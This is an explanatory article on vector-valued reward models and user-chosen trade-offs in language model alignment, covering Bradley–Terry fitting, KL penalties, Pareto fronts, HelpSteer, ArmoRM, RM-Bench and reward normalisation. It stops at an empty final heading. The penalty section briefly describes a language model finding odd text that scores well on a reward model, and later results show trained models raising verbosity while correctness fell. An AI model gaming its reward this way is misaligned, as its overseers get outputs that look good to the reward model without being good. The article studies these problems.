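# Vector-valued reward models and user-chosen trade-offs in language model alignment

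## Reward models, weights and trade-offs: the basics

A vector-valued reward model scores a language model's response separately on several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. More commonly, models are trained on a single score that stands for everything people want from a response. Keeping the scores separate lets someone decide after training how much each objective should count, and in principle each user could decide differently. Most methods for doing this with language models date from 2023 or later. They build on the ordinary single-score procedure, and their terminology comes from an older field, multi-objective reinforcement learning.

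### Learning a score from comparisons

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Training on a large body of writing makes it fluent, but the most likely continuation of a question may not be a useful answer. Developers therefore adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) in a further stage called fine-tuning, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which of any two responses a contractor would prefer. Finally,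 they trained the language model by trial and error to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

The reward model learns from comparisons because people can often say which of two responses is better more easily than they can write an ideal one. Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for a prompt x depends on their scores r:

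P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance of being chosen, and a 2-point lead raises that to about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. The difference is larger when raters choose consistently and smaller when they waver or disagree.

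### The penalty and the optimum

A reward model is reliable only for responses like those it saw in training. Pushed far enough, a language model will find odd text that scores well for no good reason. Developers guard against this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the one fine-tuned on the written examples. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the goal as

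maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model. E is the average over the responses that π produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π favours responses that the reference model rarely gives. The KL penalty also preserves variety, because without it π would do best by always giving the top-scoring response.

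This problem has an exact solution. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot help, which means that r − β log(π/π_ref) has the same value for every response. Solving for π gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the probability of a response is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward / β). The form is older than language models; *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to control theory of the 2000s, which the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered.

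β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with probabilities of 80% and 20% under the reference model, and the common one scores 0 while the rarer one scores 1. The rarer response's probability rises to about 22% with β = 10, 40% with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.5, and nearly 100% with β = 0.1. A response that the reference model would never give stays at zero probability whatever its score. Because only the ratio r/β enters the formula, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

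Real training only approximates this optimum. The common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), moves towards it by sampling responses and updating the model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), proposed by Rafailov's group, rearranges the formula so that the language model itself supplies the implied scores, then trains on the comparisons with no separate reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) set β to 0.05 in its PPO experiments, and to 0.0325 with larger reward models, on the view that a better reward model is harder to exploit and so allows a smaller β.

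### What a single score hides

Suppose someone asks how to stop taking sleeping tablets after years of use. One response gives a weekly schedule for reducing the dose. Another, which is safer but less complete, warns against stopping suddenly and tells the person to see a doctor. Of 100 raters, 60 choose the schedule and 40 choose the warning.

The Bradley–Terry model fits this split by giving the fuller answer a reward lead of log(60/40), about 0.41. That lead is the only preference information used to train the language model, and it would be the same if all 100 raters held one view and simply found the choice hard. It also doesn't show that the fuller answer is better on one objective and worse on another. If the reference model is equally likely to give either response, the optimal policy reproduces the raters' 60 to 40 split at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it exaggerates the majority's preference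 and gives the fuller answer about 98% of the time, although 40 of the 100 raters preferred the other answer.

The compression happens both within each rater's judgment and across raters. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes how helpfulness, correctness, safety and politeness all affect a rater's choice, while only the choice reaches the model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that standard reward models treat disagreement between raters as a smaller margin between the responses' scores rather than as uncertainty.

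InstructGPT illustrates both disagreement between people and conflict between objectives. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Most comparisons went to a single contractor to save money, so the data did not show which pairs people disagreed about. The objectives conflicted when, for example, a user asked for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training, then asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The trade-off therefore changed between the two stages, but the reward was a single number throughout.

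*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when people with different preferences supply the comparisons, a reward model fitted in the usual way, with comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, ranks each response by its average chance of beating the others. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. It doesn't capture how much people care, so the model's scores are not, in general, an average of what people want. The paper's example is a college admissions chatbot. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. As an invented illustration, suppose 80 students each lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20 each gain 10. The average student gains 1.2 units, but 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grant,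 so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

They also proved that no method using only such comparisons can recover the average in every case. But if the disagreement is just random noise of the same sort for every response, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average, and a single score does little harm in this respect. Ignoring the intensity of preferences is also not always a fault, since a system that catered to whoever held the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

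The same paper measured the effect of combining two objectives in one score. It used a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. It trained one reward model on each half and another on the whole dataset. One test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one. The other test counted how often each model agreed with human raters about which of two ordinary responses was more helpful.

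| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness alone does no better than chance at recognising a helpful response. The combined model performs between the other two. Nobody chose that trade-off for its merits, and it presumably depends on how many comparisons of each kind the dataset contained. The researchers tested the reward models only on ready-made pairs of responses and did not train a chatbot with each of the three.

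### Several scores, dominance and the Pareto front

The remedy under study here is to keep the scores apart. With K objectives, a prompt x and a response y have a reward vector, r(x, y) = (r₁, …, r_K), with one score for each. A balance between the objectives then takes the form of objective weights w₁, …, w_K, which are non-negative and add up to one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, use this notation for language models and combine the two in the usual way, as a weighted sum:

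R(x, y, w) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y)

Some comparisons need no objective weights at all. One option Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of options that nothing else dominates, so that improving on one objective means giving something up on another. Consider four responses to the question about sleeping tablets, with made-up scores:

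| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A: the full schedule | 1 | 0 |
| B: the warning and referral | 0 | 1 |
| C: general advice with a warning | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D: the same advice, badly explained | 0.3 | 0.3 |

C beats D on both objectives, so D is dominated. A has a perfect score for helpfulness but does not dominate D, because D scores higher on harmlessness. B does not dominate D either, because D scores higher on helpfulness. Switching between any two of A, B and C improves one objective and worsens the other. The Pareto front is therefore A, B and C, and anyone who cares only about these two objectives can discard D without knowing how much each one matters.

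Choosing among the remaining three requires more information, such as a weight for each objective. With these scores, though, no choice of weights gives C the highest weighted sum. The same definitions apply to whole models, with each model's average score over many prompts replacing a single response's score. Researchers usually draw Pareto fronts from these averages.

### Choosing before training or after it

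A developer can fix the objective weights first and train one model on the weighted sum of the rewards. This reduces the rewards to a single number and sets the trade-off before anyone uses the model. Alternatively, the developer can prepare for many possible trade-offs and leave the choice until later. This distinction comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error from a vector of rewards.

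Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give the example of a public transport system that has to keep both journey times and pollution low. If the price of pollution changes daily and working out a new plan takes longer than a day, planners do better to compute the best plan for each possible price in advance and pick one each morning. The problem is harder when there is no price, as when a new railway line might spoil a beautiful view and the committee in charge disagrees about what the view is worth. Planners can still compute a set of plans and show it to people. Roijers and colleagues argue that choosing among actual alternatives can be much easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs.

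Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object more strongly to fixing the balance beforehand. Doubling the reward for power output in a power station may not double the output, so whoever sets the rewards is guessing at the result. Fixing the balance beforehand also leaves engineers to make a decision that belongs to the people the system serves. If those people change their minds, a system built around one balance needs retraining.

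Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply the argument to AI systems meant to serve people with different values. They warn that a formula fixed in advance for everyone may represent the population's average preferences and neglect minority views. Computing a large set of models is impractical at the size of modern language models, so researchers have looked for less compute-intensive ways to postpone the choice of trade-off. Rewarded soups, for example, trains one model per objective and blends them on demand, while other methods train a single model that takes the objective weights as an input.

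In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues suggested models that take a group's preferences as an input, but warned that such models would still affect people outside the group and that someone would still have to decide whose preferences to include. These methods therefore raise two questions. The first is whether the model delivers the balance a user asks for. The second is whether letting users choose the balance respects plural values, given that developers pick the objectives and that some of the values behind them may not fit on a common scale.

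## Reward models that give several scores

To build a vector-valued reward model, a developer chooses the objectives, writes guidelines for scoring them, collects ratings of many responses, and fits a model that predicts the ratings for new responses. HelpSteer, a dataset that NVIDIA released in 2023, is a good example because NVIDIA published its guidelines as well as its ratings.

### Choosing the attributes and collecting ratings

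Before creating *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) worked with Open Assistant, a dataset in which volunteers scored responses for quality, creativity and humour. The responses were mostly helpful but sometimes inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too long. Creativity and humour also suit a short story better than a business letter. In *HelpSteer*, raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes (the usual word for objectives in datasets): overall helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

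The guidelines define a correct response as one that "is based on facts, no hallucinations, no mistakes" and covers everything the instruction asks for. They describe a low-verbosity response as "direct to the point without extra wordings" and a high-verbosity one as long-winded or detailed. Each score has a description. For example, a response that contains nothing misleading but leaves out a small amount of information gets 3 for correctness, and only a complete one gets 4. Raters judge verbosity against what the prompt calls for, so two responses of the same length can get different verbosity scores.

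A higher score isn't always better. A 4 for correctness is better than a 0, but a 4 for verbosity only means that the response is long, and a 4 for complexity means that it reads like an expert's work. A beginner may want low complexity, while a specialist may want high.

The researchers gathered 10,459 prompts. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, wrote about half, and the rest came from templates. One of NVIDIA's own models wrote four responses to each prompt. About 200 raters in the United States scored the responses after taking an English assessment, a training course and a test on 35 sample responses. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and 37,120 rated responses remained after the checks. Raters scored each response on its own, which takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair. Four responses would need six comparisons, and ten would need 45. Wang and colleagues warn that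 the ratings probably reflect American ideas of helpfulness.

Helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness scores, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together. The correlation was 0.63 with coherence and about 0.25 with both complexity and verbosity. Together, these four attributes accounted for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness, which Wang and colleagues describe as a comprehensive account of what makes responses helpful. But correctness alone accounted for 72.7% (its squared correlation with helpfulness), so the other three attributes added only 0.3 percentage points. Either correctness is most of what raters mean by helpfulness, or they had trouble scoring the two separately.

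### Fitting a model to the ratings

To predict several ratings at once, developers usually take a language model and remove its last layer, which predicts the next word. What remains turns a prompt x and a response y into a long list of numbers, f(x, y), called features. Each objective k gets its own list of coefficients v_k, and the score is

r_k(x, y) = v_k · f(x, y)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Training minimises the average squared gap between these scores and the raters' scores a_k:

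minimise E[(r₁ − a₁)² + … + (r_K − a_K)²]

Under squared error, the best prediction is the average rating of responses with the same features. If two responses have identical features and raters gave one a 4 and the other a 0, the model does best by giving both a 2.

Wang and colleagues built their version on Meta's Llama 2 13B. It had nine outputs, five for the HelpSteer attributes and four for labels from Open Assistant. They then used its predictions to train a conditioned model, which takes target scores as input.

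The alternative is to train a separate network for each objective, as Siththaranjan's group did for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each network can learn from its own dataset, but the compute needed to score a response grows with the number of objectives. The scores can also still be correlated. If raters tend to give the same responses high marks for correctness and helpfulness, two networks trained on those marks will reproduce that correlation.

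### GPT-4 as the rater, and later human datasets

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of human raters to build *UltraFeedback*. They collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 scored the roughly 256,000 responses from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each score. It scored all four responses to an instruction together, to keep the scores consistent, and gave a reason for every score. The dataset has almost seven times as many responses as HelpSteer.

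Wang and colleagues distrusted automated ratings of this kind because GPT-4's biases as a rater were unclear and people had not validated its scores. They also noted that OpenAI's terms forbid using GPT-4's output to develop competing models.

Cui and colleagues checked their reward model against four sets of human comparisons, and it agreed with the human choice 71.0% of the time on average. They had averaged GPT-4's four scores into one reward, so the model was not vector-valued. When they used a single overall score from GPT-4 instead, agreement fell slightly, to 69.9%, and most of the drop came from one of the four test sets. Scoring each aspect separately may have made the ratings more precise. But GPT-4 gave the overall scores to one response at a time, so the difference could also come from less consistent scoring.

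NVIDIA's later datasets use human annotators. *HelpSteer2* (2024) keeps the five attributes, though its guidelines rename one "Correctness/Completeness". *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added comparisons, in which annotators used a seven-option scale to rate how strongly they preferred one response to the other and explained their choice in writing. The researchers dropped pairs whose average preference was close to zero, such as those where two annotators slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other. This reduces noise, but it also removes some of the disagreement between people that a single score already hides. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collects human preferences across more tasks and languages.

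The series has therefore moved from ratings towards comparisons, though researchers have found new uses for the older ratings. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), for example, turned HelpSteer2 into a test of how well models can adjust to different target combinations of the five attributes.

### ArmoRM and its gate

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), Wang, Xiong and colleagues pooled eight datasets to build ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 objectives. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested ArmoRM and four other reward models for social bias.

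ArmoRM starts from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that several of the same researchers had already helped to train on comparisons. Wang and colleagues kept its parameters fixed and fitted 19 linear outputs to the ratings, a calculation small enough for an ordinary processor. They then had to combine the 19 scores. They considered fixed objective weights too rigid, because safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a harmful response and much less when someone wants help with mathematics. So they added a gate, a small network that takes the features of the prompt and returns an objective weight for each of the 19 scores. The final score is

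R(x, y) = g₁(x)r′₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x)r′₁₉(x, y)

where g₁(x), …, g₁₉(x) are the gate's outputs and r′ is a score after a correction for length.

As a made-up example with only two objectives, suppose a full schedule for coming off sleeping tablets scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while a warning to see a doctor scores 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety. If the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, the schedule has the higher total, 0.72 to 0.55. If the weights are swapped, the warning has the higher total, 0.75 to 0.48.

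The gate learns these weights from ten datasets of comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model with the rest of ArmoRM frozen. It gives whatever weights best predict the recorded choices, so nobody decides how much safety should count for, say, a question about sleeping tablets.

The length correction is necessary because most of the 19 scores correlate strongly with the verbosity score, and non-negative weights can't cancel this out. For each objective i, the correction subtracts a multiple of verbosity:

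r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

Wang and colleagues chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. Substituting the correction into the weighted sum shows that verbosity also has a negative coefficient, −(g₁λ₁ + … + g₁₉λ₁₉), so the gate's outputs are only part of the trade-off.

ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. The reward model it started from scored 83.6%, and a 340-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA scored 89.3%. ArmoRM improved most over its starting model on the harder chat comparisons, from 65.1% to 76.8%, and on reasoning, from 86.4% to 97.3%. The comparison doesn't include a version of ArmoRM with fixed objective weights, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the gate rather than the additional data.

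Wang and colleagues wanted people to be able to see why a reward model scores a response as it does. A developer running ArmoRM can read all 19 scores and the gate's outputs, but a person using a chatbot trained with ArmoRM can't, because training uses only the final score R and the trade-off becomes part of the chatbot's parameters. The gate's weights also depend only on the prompt, so if a hospice nurse and a frightened teenager typed the same question about sleeping tablets, the gate would produce the same objective weights for both.

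A developer couldn't publish a single set of weights either, because the weights change with every prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for examining reward models, says it is misleading to treat the gated model as one fixed direction. Someone who wants to choose the balance can bypass the gate. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) did this by mixing selected ArmoRM scores, such as honesty and verbosity, in proportions the researchers set.

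### Learning from ratings and comparisons together

ArmoRM uses ratings for its scores and comparisons for its gate. Ratings record how far apart two responses are. Converting them into comparisons loses that information, so a pair rated 1 and 5 looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3. But comparisons are easier to collect in bulk, and they don't require raters to apply a constant standard to thousands of responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* tested reward models trained on each kind of data side by side, then combined them into one that scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the best result as of October 2024.

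Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one network to produce a single score, learned from comparisons, and several attribute scores, learned from ratings. Both kinds of training affect the shared features, and the two datasets need not contain the same prompts or responses.

Their first theorem concerns the average of the attribute scores, r_m, and the single score, r_s. It assumes that the features are bounded and vary in every direction, and that whatever distinguishes chosen from rejected responses also tends to go with higher attribute ratings overall. With both sets of outputs fully trained, every response then satisfies

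r_m(x, y) ≥ c · r_s(x, y) − ε

for constants c and ε. In words, a high single score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. Zhang and colleagues take this to explain why training a language model on the single score alone works about as well as using both.

This guarantee only sets a lower bound on the average, so a response can meet it with high verbosity and low correctness. One response can also have a higher bound than another without having a higher average. And because the features are bounded, both scores are bounded too, so some ε large enough to satisfy the inequality always exists. The theorem is informative only if ε is small, and it doesn't show that ε is small.

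The second theorem states that, with enough data, joint training predicts both kinds of score with less error than training for either one alone. Ratings and comparisons both carry information about the shared parameters, so using both estimates them more precisely. The result also depends on the attributes and overall preference being correlated.

The measurements are more persuasive. The table shows how often the average of the attribute scores picked the better response on RewardBench when the model was trained on ratings alone and when comparisons were added.

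| Base model | Ratings from | Ratings only | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | HelpSteer2 (people) | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| Mistral 7B | HelpSteer2 (people) | 66.0% | 79.9% |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 76.3% | 80.7% |

The single score also improved, from 64.2% to 71.0% with Gemma 2B and HelpSteer2. An 8-billion-parameter version with a gate matched ArmoRM's average across RewardBench's four main categories, although it was trained on about 20,000 rated responses and ArmoRM on 585,400.

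Zhang and colleagues cite the Gemma results as evidence that human ratings are better than GPT-4's, since 20,000 human-rated responses improved the model more than 240,000 rated by GPT-4. In their Mistral results, GPT-4's ratings did better by ten percentage points, so which ratings are better probably depends on the model being trained.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a language model with each reward model and tracked five attribute scores. With the reward model trained on comparisons alone, only complexity and verbosity rose, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With the jointly trained reward model, all five rose. The jointly trained model also produced the attribute scores, which favors it in this test, but scores from a separate, larger reward model also improved steadily. The researchers set the KL penalty to zero, and the gap might be smaller with a penalty.

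None of these results shows that each score measures what its name suggests. The percentages in the table come from averaging all the attribute scores, and the right response can have the higher average even if the correctness and coherence scores are nearly identical.

### Where the scores fail to separate

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models respond to content or to style. Each prompt comes with a right and a wrong response. In mathematics and code, both come from repeated attempts by GPT-4o. GPT-4o then wrote a short version of each response, a detailed version, and a detailed version with headings and other formatting. The hard comparisons pair a plainer right response with a more elaborate wrong one.

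In one example, about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about quantum superposition and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" wrongly substituted. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer. The model with the best overall result, from the Skywork series, scored 70.1% across the benchmark but 46.6% on the hard comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. On hard comparisons in mathematics it scored 28.4%, which means it usually chose the more elaborate wrong answer.

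Separate scores for correctness and verbosity should help with this. To check, Liu and colleagues plotted the two scores that NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model gave to short and detailed responses. Ideally, right answers would score higher for correctness whatever their length, and detailed answers would score higher for verbosity whether right or wrong. The scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety category, where one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies. In mathematics and code, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

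Liu and colleagues conclude that the model struggles to separate correctness from other factors. The overlap could also have a simpler cause. Judging a mathematical answer may require solving the problem, which the reward model may be unable to do. Either way, the correctness score is unreliable for mathematical answers, but better ratings would help more in the first case and a more capable model would help more in the second.

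NVIDIA's model scored 56.1% on the hard comparisons, ahead of Skywork's 46.6%, but it is more than forty times as large. It is fairer to compare ArmoRM with single-score models of the same size. Zhang and colleagues list ArmoRM at 50.1% and those models at 46.6% to 53.0%, so ArmoRM's 19 objectives and length correction gave it no clear advantage.

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze existing reward models and trained a small classifier on the models' features to predict how people had rated a response on harmlessness and on the five HelpSteer attributes. If the classifier succeeds, the features contain that information, although the reward model may not use it in its final score.

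No model ranked high on all six attributes. On the harder version of the test, which sorts responses into three levels, the best accuracy for correctness was 51.5%, from a model that reached 87.3% for harmlessness. An ordinary Llama model of the same size got 46.5% for correctness, so training on preferences had helped only a little. Some of the higher scores for other attributes may be less impressive than they look. On the easier test, five of the sixteen models listed scored exactly 90.9% for complexity, which is the score a classifier would get by always giving the most common answer.

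Joint training may reduce one part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs from RM-Bench in which both responses had the same style, so their verbosity and complexity scores should have been nearly equal. After training on ratings alone, the variance of the difference between the two responses' scores was 1.29 for complexity and 0.55 for verbosity. With joint training, these variances fell to 0.11 and 0.08. The style scores were much less noisy, though this is little evidence of whether the correctness score could detect an error.

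### What a correctness score measures

Some of the entanglement comes from the guidelines. In one of HelpSteer's training examples, the task is to summarize a passage about blue light in two sentences. The first response copies the passage's opening sentence, which is accurate, but it gets 1 out of 4 for correctness because it doesn't do the task. A response that covers more of the task can earn a higher correctness rating without being more accurate, and covering more usually takes more words.

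The correlation of 0.85 between correctness and helpfulness is partly reasonable, since a wrong answer seldom helps anyone. But raters may add to it by marking a response as correct because it looks useful when they can't easily check its claims, and we can't tell from the ratings how often this happened.

A reward model can learn to link its correctness score to length even if the ratings it is trained on are perfect. Suppose that raters give every right answer to a mathematics problem a 4 and every wrong one a 0, and that 70% of detailed answers and 50% of short answers are right. Suppose also that the network's features encode how long an answer is but not whether it contains a mistake. The prediction with the smallest squared error is then 2.8 for every detailed answer and 2.0 for every short one. A detailed wrong answer therefore gets a higher correctness score than a short right one,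 which is the error RM-Bench found in its hard comparisons. ArmoRM is particularly vulnerable to this because its correctness score is a linear readout of features that an earlier reward model learned from overall preferences.

ArmoRM subtracts a verbosity score, which on average removes the advantage of longer answers. This doesn't add the missing information about which answers are right, and it also lowers the score of a detailed answer that needed the detail.

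## Turning several scores into one training target

Developers need a rule for combining several scores before they can train on them. Most use the weighted sum, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls by far the most popular rule for decision problems with several objectives.

### The weighted sum and its exchange rate

If a developer gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and harmlessness a weight of 0.3, one extra point of helpfulness makes up for the loss of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, points of harmlessness. This exchange rate is the same everywhere on the scale. Raising harmlessness from 0.1 to 0.3 adds as much to the total as raising it from 0.8 to 1.0, even though the first change might turn a dangerous answer into a borderline one and the second makes a safe answer slightly safer. Many people would not trade this way. They might give up a little safety for a lot of useful detail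 when an answer is already safe, but refuse the same trade when the answer is risky.

The constant rate also limits which responses can get the highest total. With helpfulness listed first, the sleeping-tablet responses scored (1, 0) for the full schedule (A), (0, 1) for the warning (B) and (0.4, 0.4) for the general advice (C). If helpfulness has weight w and the other score has weight 1 − w, the totals are w for A, 1 − w for B and 0.4 for C. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so C never has the highest total, whatever the weights.

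On a graph with one objective on each axis, all the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means sliding this line outwards to the last response it touches. That response is never C, because C lies inside the straight line from A to B. If C scored 0.6 on both objectives, it would lie beyond that line and would have the highest sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. Roijers and colleagues use the term "convex hull" for the set of options that have the highest sum under some choice of weights. This set may be smaller than the Pareto front.

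### Averages and single responses

A language model can give different responses to the same prompt. If it gives A half the time and B half the time, it averages 0.5 on each objective, which is higher than C's score on both. Judged by averages, C is not on the Pareto front, so the weighted sum has missed nothing. But each user still gets either a schedule without a warning or a warning without a schedule, even if they wanted something in between.

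Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove the general result that when policies can choose at random, the set of average scores they can reach is convex, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. When policies must always make the same choice in the same situation, some Pareto-optimal ones maximise no weighted sum. The weights have to be positive because a policy that maximises a sum with a zero weight may not be Pareto-optimal. For example, if all the weight is on the first objective, options scoring (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7) tie, although the second dominates the first.

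Language models normally sample their responses, so the more favourable result seems to apply to them. But that result assumes the model can express every mixture, and a network with limited capacity may not. A chatbot that always picks its likeliest next word gives only one response per prompt, though it can still mix across prompts by answering some like A and others like B. Whether the weighted sum misses part of the front therefore depends on what the model can express and on whether people care about averages or about the single answer they get.

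The KL penalty leaves some probability on responses with lower weighted sums. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the penalised optimum keeps its usual form with several objectives, so each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(weighted sum / β). Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equally often, β is 0.1 and the weights are equal. The three exponentials are e⁵, e⁵ and e⁴, so A and B each appear about 42% of the time and C about 16%. C appears only because of the penalty, and a smaller β would make it rarer.

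Weighted sums also give poor control over mixtures. With equal weights, every mixture of A and B has the same total, 0.5. With any other weights, either pure A or pure B scores highest. Without a penalty, moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the model from always giving B to always giving A. Qiu and colleagues identify this as a weakness of the weighted sum even where it can reach the whole front. The penalty makes the switch gradual but still steep. At β = 0.1, A's share is 42% when w is 0.5, 79% when w is 0.6 and 94% when w is 0.7, so someone who asked for 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness would get the full schedule almost every time.

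### Scale and normalisation

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of its score. Multiplying every harmlessness score by 10 doesn't change how harmless the responses are, but it makes stated weights of 0.5 and 0.5 act like 0.09 for helpfulness and 0.91 for harmlessness. The total is also 5.5 times what those effective weights would give, which has the same effect as dividing β by 5.5.

Reward models have arbitrary scales. Raters who agree on an objective produce larger score gaps, so that objective can influence training more than its weight suggests. *Two is better than one* (2026) measured a similar effect in reinforcement learning with two rewards, one between 0 and 1 and the other on a scale that depended on the model's vocabulary size. When the researchers added the rewards before normalising them, the second contributed roughly ten times as much to the training signal as the first,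 and the model's accuracy suffered.

Normalisation puts the scores on a common scale first. The min-max method maps the lowest score in a set to 0 and the highest to 1:

r′ = (r − min) / (max − min)

With min-max normalisation, one extreme score can squeeze the others together. If four responses score 0, 1, 2 and 10, their scores become 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, which puts the first three in the bottom fifth of the range. Rank normalisation uses only the order of the scores and gives 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Any rescaling that keeps the order leaves these values unchanged, but they no longer show that the last response was far ahead of the others.

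Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, use a softer rank. They compare each response with every other one in the batch, pass the difference in scores through an S-shaped function that returns a number between 0 and 1, and average the results. A steep function gives the plain rank, while a gentler one keeps some information about how far apart the scores are. They use the soft rank only to choose which objective weights to train on next, and the language model still learns from the raw weighted sum. Replacing the soft rank with min-max scaling made little difference to the trade-offs the model reached. The practical advantage of ranks is that they don't require knowing each reward's range in advance.

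A third method, the z-score, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that z-scores are fragile when rewards are binary, tied or skewed. For example, if a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, and four of eight responses to a prompt pass, the gap between a pass and a fail becomes 2. If only one passes, the gap becomes about 3, so a pass counts for more.

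This is part of a wider problem with normalising within each group of responses. If all eight are nearly equally harmless, dividing by their tiny spread makes trivial differences in harmlessness look as large as serious differences in helpfulness. The relative weight of the two scores then changes from prompt to prompt without anyone choosing it. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) instead computes the mean and spread once, from the model's responses before reinforcement learning begins, and keeps them fixed. That makes the weighting stable, but the figures describe the model as it was before training.

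It also matters whether the rewards are normalised before or after they are added. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that adding the rewards first and normalising the total loses information. Suppose two responses are scored on two pass-or-fail tests, and the first response fails both. If the second passes one test, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it passes both, they are 0 and 2. Normalisation turns either pair into −0.71 and 0.71, so passing both tests earns no more credit than passing one. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds them, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the second response passes both. It beat GRPO in all three of NVIDIA's test areas, and on one set of competition mathematics problems it raised a model's accuracy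 by up to 6.3% while keeping more of the responses short.

Even after this correction, when one objective was much easier than another, the model often concentrated on the easy one regardless of the weights. Liu and colleagues got better results with a gate, which gives the easier reward only when the harder one passes a threshold. The developer then has to choose the threshold as well as the weights.

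### Rules that don't fix an exchange rate

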